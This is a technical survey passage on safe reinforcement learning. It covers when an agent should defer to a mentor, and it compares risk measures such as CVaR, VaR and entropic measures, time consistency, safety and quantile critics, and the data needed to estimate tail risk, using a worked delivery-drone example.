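A mentor who survives each step with probability 0.999 has about a 0.37 chance of surviving 1,000 steps (0.999^1000). An agent that copies this mentor exactly has the same chance of survival and zero regret. Over 10,000 steps, the mentor's chance falls below 1 in 20,000. Even a reckless agent then has almost no regret, because regret can never exceed the mentor's chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

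The irreducible part of the risk therefore cancels out whenever the agent and mentor act alike. A mentor who always flies the drone has about an even chance of getting through 34 flights without a crash, and an agent that learned to do the same would satisfy the theorem despite having the same risk of crashing.

Irreducible risk does not affect when this agent asks either. The algorithm does not receive the payoffs, so with the same inputs and the same mentor it would make the same requests whether the crash rate was 2 per cent or 20. Unlike the pessimistic agent, though, this agent adopts the mentor's caution. If the mentor sends the truck because they dislike crashes, the agent learns to send the truck without learning the reason. It can then follow the mentor's risk attitude without asking again, which is useful only if the principal shares that attitude.

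### When actions cannot be undone

In the 2024 model, the agent has no goal besides avoiding catastrophe, and regret compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of inputs. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which the agent also seeks reward, its actions determine where it goes next, some moves are irreversible, and nobody resets it. Here regret compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the difference in reward adds to the agent's regret at every later step. A comparison based only on what was still achievable from Hell would count the agent as successful.

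The proof has three stages. The first converts an ordinary learner, which sees the correct action after every step, into one that sees it only on a random share of steps. The second adds a rule to ask in unfamiliar states, which gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with this guarantee across all suitable payoff functions also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. It divides the shortfall into the part due to being in worse states than the mentor and the part due to choosing worse actions in those states, and bounds each. Regret and the number of queries therefore both grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states.

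Both bounds again grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps T, at roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so with n = 10 dimensions a million steps could still involve some 530,000 requests. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a distance measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the second X-ray as familiar.

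### Telling the two kinds of deferral apart

These results suggest that one way to find out why an agent defers is to put it in the same situation many times and observe its behaviour. If it defers in order to learn, it should do so less often over time, as both the pessimistic agent and the agents of Plaut and colleagues do. If the drone hands over because a 2 per cent chance of −200 is more risk than its principal will accept, it should do so as readily on the thousandth windy morning as on the first. If a system hands over in states that are either novel or risky, as ThriftyDAgger does, repetition should remove only the requests due to novelty.

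But a request can persist for other reasons. The hospital may have reserved the decision for its dispatcher. In the Atari study by Saunders and colleagues, the trained blocker stays in place no matter what the agent has learned. An agent may also keep asking a question that can be answered because its designers gave it no way to remember the answer.

A useful test of learning is whether the answer changes what the agent does later, when no mentor is available. A useful demonstration should change how the agent acts in the same situation and in similar ones. Handing over control because of the gust should leave its estimate at 2 per cent and its preferred action unchanged. A question about the principal's tolerance counts as learning by this test, because the answer can keep the drone on the ground from then on.

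The fallback also matters here, because some fallbacks provide no answer to learn from. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without a mentor that must either follow an existing policy, with possibly unlimited losses, or abstain for a reward of zero. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened. It has to learn by acting in fairly familiar situations, and if every situation is very unfamiliar, it can't learn safely and must keep abstaining. Similarly, a drone that switches to automatic landing whenever conditions are strange would keep doing so indefinitely, and the repetition would make this look like deferral over irreducible risk even though the drone's uncertainty is reducible.

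The most direct way to test whether an agent defers in order to learn is to give it a mentor who has no better forecast, no greater skill and no extra options. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes deferral from clarification, in which the agent keeps control and asks only if the most it expects to learn outweighs the burden of asking. A 2 per cent chance of a gust amounts to about 0.14 bits of uncertainty, and this mentor can remove none of it. A principal who is equally likely to accept or refuse the gamble can supply one bit by answering. An agent that weighs such gains should therefore stop asking about the gust but might still ask about the principal's risk tolerance. If it keeps handing over the flight when it already knows that tolerance, it must have a reason other than gaining information, such as a rule about who may decide.

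This test can fail for agents that never check what their mentor knows. The algorithm in the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, for example, treats the mentor's action as the standard to match. In unfamiliar weather, it would consult a mentor whose forecast was no better than its own as often as a better-informed one, and it would stop once the weather became familiar. Repeating the same weather therefore reveals more about that agent than changing the mentor.

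### The ASK study

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, tested ASK, a system that consults a language model in response to both kinds of uncertainty. They used FrozenLake, a game in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for crossing a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. They trained a policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and then left it unchanged. At each step, ASK runs the policy's network 100 times, randomly switching off a fifth of it each time. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among the 100 outputs, and aleatoric uncertainty by the average spread of probability across the four possible moves. If the sum reaches a threshold, ASK sends a language model a description of the nearby squares, along with the policy's suggested move, and normally plays the move the language model returns.

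This made almost no difference on new maps of the same size as the training maps. On 8×8 maps the policy scored 0.79 alone. No language model raised that score, and one with 3 billion parameters lowered it to 0.71. The gains came when Monteiro and colleagues trained the policy on 8×8 maps and tested it on smaller ones. The table gives the average reward over 100 games.

| Map size | Policy alone | With 32-billion-parameter model | With 72-billion-parameter model |
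|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters never scored above 0.07 in these tests. This is good evidence that a capable adviser can rescue a policy that would otherwise fail, but it does not isolate the effect of irreducible uncertainty. ASK adds the two measures together, and Monteiro and colleagues did not test a version that used only one. In the tests on smaller maps, the sum reached the threshold at every step, so the benefit came from consulting the language model constantly rather than from choosing when to ask.

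The aleatoric measure also describes the policy's choice of move, not the outcome. A policy that is equally likely to choose either of two safe routes scores high on it, while one that always launches the drone scores zero despite the 2 per cent chance of a crash. The game also involved no chance, because Monteiro and colleagues used only the version of FrozenLake in which the agent always moves in the intended direction, not the version in which it can slip.

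Abouelazm and colleagues' measure for their self-driving car comes closer to what the drone faces. They keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate and base the aleatoric part on the spread of the worst returns predicted for the car's next action. But their expert could see vehicles that the car could not, so their results do not isolate the effect either. A cleaner experiment would train a policy on the slippery version of FrozenLake until it had learned the odds of slipping, and provide an adviser with the same view and the same skill. Varying the chance of slipping would then show whether handing over control ever improved the result.

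## Measuring risk, in one decision and over many steps

A risk measure turns a whole return distribution into one number, so that the drone's two possible returns, 10 and −200, can be compared with the truck's 4. The simplest risk measure is the average, which is higher for the drone. Others give the crash more weight, and their results differ enough that the choice of measure can determine whether the agent flies the drone, sends the truck or calls a dispatcher.

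### Six measures applied to the drone

The table applies six risk measures to flying, two of them at two settings. X is the return from one delivery, and higher is better for every measure except variance. The truck always returns 4, so its variance is 0 and its value under every other measure is 4.

| Measure | Formula | Flying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | E[X] | 5.8 | Fly |
| Variance | E[(X − E[X])²] | 864 (standard deviation 29.4) | Truck |
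| Value at risk, 5% | lowest x with P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.05 | 10 | Fly |
| CVaR, 5% | maximum over z of z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/0.05 | −74 | Truck |
| CVaR, 1% | the same with 0.01 | −200 | Truck |
| Entropic, β = 0.001 | −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)] | 5.3 | Fly |
| Entropic, β = 0.005 | the same | 2.7 | Truck |
| Worst case | lowest possible X | −200 | Truck |

Variance measures spread in both directions, so minimising it alone can mean choosing a certain loss over an uncertain gain. Engineers usually subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean instead. If that multiple is c, flying is worth 5.8 − 864c, which is more than 4 only if c is below about 0.002.

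Value at risk (VaR) at level α is a return that the agent falls short of with probability at most α. The 5% VaR of flying is +10, because the drone crashes only 2% of the time, and it would still be +10 if a crash meant −1,000,000. The 1% VaR of flying is −200. VaR therefore works like a yes-or-no test of whether the bad event's probability exceeds α. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) relate it to chance constraints, which cap the probability of a bad event, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* They think such limits suit events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not cases where the size of the loss varies.

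CVaR averages the worst cases. Of the worst 5 per cent of flights, 2 percentage points are crashes and the other 3 are ordinary deliveries, so the average is (0.02 × −200 + 0.03 × 10)/0.05 = −74. A common shortcut, averaging all returns no higher than the VaR, wrongly gives 5.8 here, because no flight returns more than 10 and so every flight is included. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treat CVaR for distributions like this one, where many outcomes share the same value. Such distributions are common in practice because many models use a finite list of scenarios.

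The formula in the table handles the lumps correctly. For the drone the best z is 10, and the average shortfall below 10 is 0.02 × 210 = 4.2. For any α of at least 0.02,

CVaR at level α = 10 − 4.2/α

At α = 1 this is 5.8, the mean, and at α = 0.02 or below it is −200. Flying is better than the truck only if α is above 0.7, so a principal who cares about the worst half of outcomes, or the worst twentieth, will want the truck. If only a dispatcher may send the truck, the handover lowers its value by 1, to 3, and the two options tie at α = 0.6. A principal with an α between 0.6 and 0.7 would then want the truck only if the agent could send it without a handover.

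The entropic measure passes each return through an exponential, which gives large losses extra weight, and then converts the average back to the scale of rewards. A larger β gives large losses more weight. Flying and the truck have the same entropic value when β is about 0.0033. As β approaches 0, the entropic value approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone object to using the worst case because a self-driving car whose only aim was never to crash would stay in the garage.

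### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For payoffs, they are:

- monotonicity: an option that pays at least as much as another in every eventuality has at least as high a value;
- translation: adding a sure amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value;
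- positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the value;
- superadditivity: two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use coherent measures too. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit against future losses. Under the 5% CVaR, the deposit would be 74 per flight. A handover that costs 1 and leaves the odds unchanged would raise it to 75, by the translation property.

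Measures that lack one of these properties can lead to strange choices. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimises this sum therefore picks the second, because its costs are closer together.

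The entropic measure lacks positive homogeneity, so the choice between the drone and the truck depends on the units of reward. With β = 0.001, the choice is the drone. If the hospital switches to units a fifth as large, every reward becomes five times bigger, and the choice under the same β is the truck.

VaR lacks superadditivity. Suppose the hospital can send two loads in one drone, for a return of 20 or −400, or in two drones that crash independently. At the 3 per cent level, the VaR of the single drone is 20, because it crashes only 2 per cent of the time. With two drones, at least one crashes 3.96 per cent of the time, so the VaR is −190, and a hospital that goes by VaR will put both loads in one drone. CVaR at the same level is −260 for the single drone and about −193 for the pair, so a hospital that goes by CVaR will split the loads. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures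 of Risk*, made this complaint about VaR when it was the main tool for measuring financial risk. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

### CVaR as pessimism about the odds

Equivalently, CVaR is the lowest average return that an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, as long as they still add up to 1 and none grows by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.05, the adversary can raise the chance of a crash 20-fold, from 0.02 to 0.40, and the average return becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 200 = −74. At α = 0.7, the chance of a crash rises to just under 2.9 per cent, at which the truck and the drone have the same average return.

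Majumdar and Pavone explain that every coherent measure can be read this way, each with its own set of permitted probabilities. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists entropic value at risk (EVaR) alongside CVaR as a coherent measure. EVaR limits the overall distance between the altered and true probabilities, using a standard measure from information theory, instead of capping each outcome's probability separately. At the 5% level, the adversary can raise the chance of a crash to about 0.87, which makes flying worth about −172.

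In a single decision, an agent that maximises CVaR therefore acts like one that doubts the 2 per cent figure. Evidence narrows the set of models that Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers, but the set of probabilities behind CVaR depends only on the true odds and α, so further flights don't narrow it. The CVaR agent can stay cautious about a gamble permanently, even when it knows the odds exactly.

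### Applying CVaR to the total or to each step

Most agents make many decisions, and CVaR can apply to them in two ways. Static CVaR averages the worst fraction of total returns once, over the whole sequence. Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step. At each step, it adds the immediate reward to the value already computed for the next state, then averages the worst fraction of these sums.

Suppose each of two independent steps loses 1 with probability 1/2, and α is 0.5. The total loss is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4. The worst half consists of the quarter that loses 2 and another quarter that loses 1, so the static CVaR is their average, 1.5. The nested CVaR is calculated one step at a time, starting with the second step, whose worst half is a loss of 1. Adding the first step's loss gives a total of 1 or 2 with equal probability. The worst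 half of that is 2, so the nested CVaR is 2.

The nested calculation takes the worst half of the worst half. Over ten such steps it gives a loss of 10, which happens about once in a thousand runs, while static CVaR gives about 6.2. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, prefer static CVaR because nested measures often make agents too conservative and do not necessarily describe the tail of the total return, which is what people usually mean by risk. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also calls nested measures hard to interpret.

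Static CVaR is also ambiguous, because someone has to decide what counts as the total. For one delivery at the 5% level, flying is worth −74 and the truck 4. If 2,000 independent deliveries are counted as one total, good and bad luck largely even out. In the worst 5% of cases, the drone crashes about 53 times on average and the total is roughly 8,800, compared with 8,000 for the truck. A principal using the same α should therefore choose the truck for a single delivery but the drone for all 2,000. Nested CVaR still values each flight at −74, however many there are.

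### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent can also recompute the static CVaR of its future returns at every step, with the same α. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how this leads an agent to abandon its own plan. In the paper's example, if the agent sets out, it receives 2 with probability 0.9 and runs into trouble with probability 0.1. If it runs into trouble, it has to choose between stopping, which gives 0, and going on, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 or −2 with probability 0.1.

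Let α be 0.1. Before the agent sets out, the worst tenth of its outcomes are exactly the runs that end up in trouble. Those runs average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it plans to go on and 0 if it plans to stop, so it plans to go on. Once it is in trouble, it considers only what can still happen. The worst tenth of outcomes from going on now average −2, so it stops.

If stopping means handing over to a fallback, this agent plans to keep control but gives it up as soon as anything goes wrong. By its original calculation, the handover lowers its CVaR from 0.7 to 0. One remedy is to commit to the original plan, which amounts to changing α along the way. In this example, α rises from 0.1 at the start to 1 once something goes wrong. The committed agent becomes risk-neutral in an emergency, because the emergency is already the worst tenth of its outcomes and it can only raise the average within that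 tenth. A principal who wants the agent to be most cautious when something has gone wrong should not want it to follow static CVaR strictly.

Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a small simulated grid. Leaving the grid on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom gives −15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. With α at 0.18, the committed agent heads right from every square. The agent that restarts its calculation heads right but turns back if it slips to a lower row, and the nested agent gives up at the start. At much higher or lower α, the three behave more alike. Nesting can also give very unlikely events a large influence. When Gagne and Dayan added a branch with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at −5, the nested agent, with α at 0.1, accepted a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid it.

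The agent can also hand over too early and regret it. Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 can take a delivery job or hand it to a dispatcher, which is worth −1. The job is equally likely to be routine, worth exactly 0, or urgent, worth 20 with probability 3/4 and −20 with probability 1/4. The agent learns which it is only after deciding. Before then, −20 has probability 1/8 and 0 has probability 1/2, so the worst half of outcomes averages −5, and the agent hands over. If the job turns out to be routine, keeping it was worth 0. If it turns out to be urgent, the worst half is an even mixture of −20 and 20, which also averages 0. In both cases 0 is better than −1, so the agent regrets handing over.

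Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example, in which a plan fails a CVaR test at the start but passes it one step later whatever happens in between. Nested CVaR prevents this reversal. Under it, the job is worth 0 in both cases at the second stage, so it is also worth 0 at the first, and the agent keeps it.

Researchers call a measure time-consistent if new information never reverses its rankings in this way. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) notes that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the expected value and the worst case give the same value whether applied once to the total or step by step. The entropic measure also has this property, but it depends on the units used. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) gives it as the standard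 example of a risk-sensitive criterion that suits step-by-step calculation.

Whether a policy is consistent depends on how the agent measures risk later, so inconsistency is not always irrational. Shapiro and Li prove that if no other policy is uniformly better than a given one, they can construct later-stage risk measures that make the given policy consistent. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites Godin's 2016 result that static CVaR is consistent if α may vary over time, but adds that the right sequence of α is hard to derive.

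### Keeping track of the target

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. It requires the best action to depend only on the current state, but under static CVaR the best action also depends on what the agent has already won or lost. Bäuerle and Ott solved this problem in 2011 by adding one number to the state. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses a version of this method.

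1. Choose a target b for the total return. For this target, the CVaR formula rewards the agent for making its expected shortfall below b as small as possible.
2. After each step, subtract the reward just received, so that b is always the amount still needed.
3. Treat the ordinary state and b together as the new state, and find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall by working backwards.
4. Do this for every starting target, and choose the one for which b minus the expected shortfall divided by α is highest.

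In Gagne and Dayan's example, the best starting target is 1. An agent in trouble has earned nothing yet, so it still needs 1. If it stops, it falls 1 short. If it goes on, it falls 3 short with probability 0.1, an average shortfall of 0.3, so it goes on as planned. An agent that began in the same trouble would choose a target of 0 and stop.

A dispatcher who takes over mid-task can see the drone's position and remaining battery, but these do not determine the best action under static CVaR. The agent also has to pass on its target, or the dispatcher will in effect start a new calculation from the moment of handover.

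The method also has the practical drawback that the agent gets no feedback until the end, when its final shortfall is known, even if the task gives rewards at every step. Muni and colleagues rewrite the calculation so that each step earns credit for how much it changes the shortfall. They show that the rewritten version has the same optimal policies and is easier to combine with ordinary learning methods.

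### Why tracking the risk level fails

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed adding the risk level to the state in place of the target. A risk level lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to handle than a running total, and the method seemed to offer one policy for every α. The method uses the adversary from the second definition of CVaR. At each step the adversary reweights the possible next states, and α in each state changes by the same factor as that state's probability. If the adversary makes a state 1.5 times as likely, α in that state becomes 1.5 times as large.

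This method gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) found that it can fail when the agent uses it to choose a policy, however finely the computer divides the risk levels. It can fail because the calculation lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has chosen the weights, whereas in reality the agent has to settle on a policy before the adversary responds. Several later papers had relied on the method, including work on planning for automated vehicles.

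The main example in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows what goes wrong. In it, α starts at 0.5, and the agent moves with equal probability to a state where it can choose between two actions or to one where it has no choice. The method produces a policy that takes action 2 in the choice state if the risk level there is at most 0.5, and action 1 if it is higher. The calculation leaves the level at 0.5, so the agent takes action 2. But under action 2, the worst half of all outcomes is the half that passes through the choice state. To find the true CVaR, the adversary has to double the probability of that state, which raises the risk level there to 1, where the policy takes action 1. No assignment of risk levels is therefore consistent with both the policy and its worst outcomes.

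Godbout and Durand prove that the method's value is never lower than the policy's true CVaR, and that it is too high exactly when no consistent assignment exists. An agent that hands over control when this value is too low may therefore keep control when it should not, because any error makes its worst outcomes look better than they are.

They also prove that no refinement of the method can produce a single policy that is optimal for every α. In the same example, the best action is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, yet all three lead to a risk level of 0.5 in the choice state. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level therefore can't choose the best action for all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Hau and colleagues point out that tracking the target avoids the error. Muni and colleagues' version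 also computes values for all starting targets in one run, so a principal who changes α only has to choose the target again.

### Small risks that add up

Many safety rules limit the risk of each step, but small risks can accumulate into a large one over a whole task. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. An agent that hands over control only when the risk of the next step exceeds 1 per cent would never do so if every step had a 0.9 per cent risk, but its chance of disaster over 200 steps would still be about 84 per cent.

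The alternative is a joint limit, which caps the probability that anything goes wrong from start to finish. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe joint limits as hard to optimise directly. Researchers usually replace them with a limit on the expected number of violations, using the inequality

P(at least one violation) ≤ expected number of violations

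To keep the lifetime risk over 200 steps below 5 per cent, it is enough to keep the risk at each step below 0.05/200, or 0.025 per cent. That limit is forty times stricter than a limit of 1 per cent per step.

The two sides of the inequality can be far apart. An expected two violations in 200 steps could mean exactly two in every run, making every run unsafe, or 200 in 1 per cent of runs and none in the rest. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that meeting a safety requirement on average over the steps is necessary for a safe trajectory but not sufficient. However, *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) finds that policies trained using the expected number of violations can be much safer than required, and so give up reward unnecessarily. If a crash ends the drone's task, the drone can crash at most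 once, so the expected number of crashes equals the probability of a crash.

A joint limit can also produce odd behaviour. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulate a delivery robot that has to reach its target safely at least 60 per cent of the time while using little energy. Under the standard method, the robot meets the limit by sometimes giving up on the delivery, because failed runs use little energy, and taking a long, safe route the rest of the time. Schmid and colleagues instead count only the energy used in successful runs. They add the energy used so far to the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott add the target, and average energy use in successful runs falls from 21.8 to 19.7.

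Joint limits raise the problem of consistency again. Suppose a drone is allowed a 5 per cent chance of crashing over its lifetime and has flown safely for a month. It could count the risks it has already taken against that limit, or it could start again with the full 5 per cent. A drone that starts again every day has only a daily limit, even though each reset seems reasonable because past flights can no longer crash. After 200 days of using the full 5 per cent each day, its chance of having crashed would be above 99.99 per cent.

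### Objections to CVaR

For one choice with two outcomes, a larger penalty can have the same effect as CVaR. If the hospital valued a crash at −4,190 instead of −200, the plain average for flying would also be −74. If the −200 already includes the hospital's dread of a crash, using CVaR counts it twice. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this by requiring costs to be in money, so that only the risk measure expresses risk aversion. They also warn that adjusting penalties until a robot looks careful can make it act irrationally in other situations. Mirzanejad and colleagues add that no set of penalties can represent some common attitudes to risk, such as the preference for certainty in the Allais paradox, which contradicts expected utility.

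Another complaint is that CVaR leaves out everything above the tail. At an α of 2 per cent or less, flying is worth −200 whether a successful delivery earns 10 or 10,000. Mirzanejad and colleagues therefore favour measures that weight every outcome by its rank from best to worst. One of these squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For the drone, the weight on success falls from 0.98 to 0.9604, and flying is worth about 1.7. This is also the average return from the worse of two independent flights, which makes it fairly easy to explain to a principal. The drone and the truck tie if the exponent is about 1.43 instead of 2.

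Averaging CVaR over several levels can meet this objection. Majumdar and Pavone show that such averages are exactly the measures that satisfy their six axioms, which are the four coherence properties and two more. A principal could put 98 per cent of the weight on the mean and 2 per cent on the 5% CVaR. Flying would then be worth 4.2, and the drone would fly. With 3 per cent on the CVaR, the truck would be the better choice.

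The choice of α can also look arbitrary. This hardly matters in the plain drone example, because an agent using any α below 0.7 sends the truck. It matters more when every option carries some risk. Suppose there is no truck, but a pilot with a 1% crash rate is available at a cost of 1. At the 5% level, calling the pilot raises the CVaR from −74 to −33. At the 1% level, it lowers the CVaR from −200 to −201, because the worst 1% of flights are all crashes with either controller. An agent using the 1% level will therefore not call the pilot, even though a smaller α seems more cautious and the pilot would halve the chance of a crash.

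Choosing α well therefore means checking what it implies for the options at hand, and the principal has to judge the result. People's choices offer some evidence about reasonable values. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the decisions of 792 people in a simple two-stage game. The model described about 40 per cent of the players better than a model based on averages did, and many of those players had a fitted α below 0.2. But the players were also unsure of the odds, so these figures reflect both dislike of risk and dislike of not knowing the odds.

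Shapiro and Li raise a statistical objection to CVaR. They prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can move it by any amount, if the change gives a small probability to a sufficiently extreme outcome. Suppose the drone has a further 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100,000. The 5% CVaR of flying falls from −74 to about −2,070, while the 5% VaR stays at +10. The usual reply, which Shapiro and Li acknowledge, is that a measure of risk should respond to the possibility of a huge loss. The mean is also sensitive to this change, falling from 5.8 to about −94. Still, an agent that uses CVaR depends heavily on its estimates of the rarest outcomes, for which it has the least data.

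## Estimating the tail from experience

The drone's 2 per cent comes from a long log of flights in the same conditions. Most agents have no such log for their exact situation, so they estimate risk with a critic, a learned function that predicts what will follow an action. A safety critic predicts the probability of a violation, such as a crash, and a quantile critic predicts the whole return distribution. Either kind outputs an estimate for any state, including states it has no data about.

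### The safety critic

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a safety critic to decide when a recovery policy should take over from a robot's task policy. The critic, Q, satisfies

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ · E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

where cₜ is 1 if the state sₜ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. In a violating state, Q is 1 and the episode ends. In any other state, Q is the discounted average of its value one step later. The network learns by moving its prediction for each recorded step towards the right-hand side, which it computes from its own prediction for the next step.

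The critic needs recorded steps, each labeled as a violation or not. Thananjeyan and colleagues also give it examples of violations before the robot starts learning the task, so that the robot causes fewer itself.

The output is a true probability only if γ is 1. With γ at 0.99, a crash certain to happen in 50 steps has a value of about 0.6. If the ridge is 50 steps away, the drone's 2 per cent risk is estimated at 1.2 per cent, and a principal with a limit of 1.5 per cent would approve the flight by mistake. The estimate also assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy, including any recovery policy, so it does not measure the unavoidable risk. Because the label is yes or no, a bent propeller counts the same as a lost drone if both are violations.

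### Quantile critics

The quantile at level τ is the return that a fraction τ of outcomes fall below. A network can learn it from single outcomes by minimising an asymmetric penalty. If the outcome is higher than the prediction by u, the penalty is τu, and if it is lower by u, the penalty is (1 − τ)u. At τ = 0.05, the penalty for predicting too high is therefore 19 times the penalty for predicting too low by the same amount, and the prediction settles where 5 per cent of outcomes fall below it.

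Some networks learn a fixed set of quantiles, but the implicit quantile network, which Abouelazm and colleagues use for their self-driving car, takes the quantile level τ as an input and can output any quantile. The agent estimates CVaR by drawing values of τ at random between 0 and α and averaging the outputs. For the drone, the quantile is −200 at levels below 0.02 and 10 above, so averaging the draws at α = 0.05 gives the same −74 as before.

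A quantile critic learns from rewards, without violation labels, and estimates how bad the bad outcomes are. It can still miss a rare one. A network with 20 evenly spaced quantiles typically has them at levels 0.025, 0.075 and so on. The crash affects only levels below 0.02, so even after perfect training all 20 quantiles would be 10 and the flight would look riskless. With 50 quantiles, the lowest is at 0.01 and captures the crash.

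### How many trials a tail needs

Only about αN of N runs contribute to a direct estimate of the tail. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size. With α at 0.05, a thousand flights supply about 50 such runs, of which about 20 are crashes and the rest are ordinary deliveries.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a formula that shows what this does to accuracy. If any return short of the best possible one is rarer than α, then

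CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × best return)/α

Estimating CVaR divides any error in the mean by α, so for the drone at the 5% level the error becomes 20 times as large. After 1,000 flights, the standard error is about 0.9 for the mean and 19 for CVaR. Estimating the mean to within 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 3,300 flights, compared with about 1.3 million for CVaR.

General results also show that a smaller α requires more data. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that, for agents that learn from a simulator and maximise nested CVaR, the number of samples needed for a good policy grows as 1/α² in the hardest problems. An algorithm analysed earlier in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) achieves this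 rate, so moving from the worst 5 per cent to the worst 1 per cent multiplies the requirement by about 25. For static CVaR, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves a lower bound on how far a learning agent falls short of the best policy. By that bound, the same move requires at least five times as many episodes to keep the average shortfall per episode constant. These results show how the requirement grows, but not how many flights a particular drone needs.

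If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A hundred flights without a crash therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash rates above about 3 per cent. The drone with the 2 per cent crash rate has a 13 per cent chance of flying a hundred times without crashing.

The number of crash-free flights needed to show that flying is better than the truck depends on the risk measure. Flying has a better average if the crash rate is below 2.9 per cent, which 104 flights without a crash would show. Under the 5% CVaR, flying is better only if the rate is below about 0.14 per cent, which would take some 2,100 crash-free flights to show. Two crashes in the first 100 flights would be enough to show that flying is worse by this measure. An agent can often learn quickly that a gamble is too risky for a cautious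 principal, but it needs a long record to learn that one is safe enough.

The worst-case criterion is the extreme case of this problem, and Mortensen and Talebi prove that no finite number of samples is enough to learn it in general. Their proof compares a world in which an action always succeeds with one in which it very rarely fails. The worst-case outcomes in the two worlds are very different, but a run of successes of any length could have come from either.

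### Getting more from the same budget

An agent with a simulator can start test runs in the states that lead to the worst outcomes. Complete runs seldom reach those states, so most of their steps provide little information about the tail. Bourigault and colleagues use a small pilot study to calculate how much the uncertainty about each state and action affects the CVaR estimate, then sample most where the effect is largest. On standard test problems, their method needed between a quarter and a half as many simulated steps as complete runs to reach the same accuracy. For the drone, this would mean starting many simulated flights just before the ridge.

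The pilot study can miss the rare outcome, and the method then takes too few samples where the danger is. When Bourigault and colleagues tested chains of language-model calls, this happened with two of the six models, whose squared errors were 1.38 and 1.77 times those from spreading the samples evenly. They fixed this by basing half of the allocation on how often runs visit each state. For all six models, the error was then less than a tenth of what even sampling gave.

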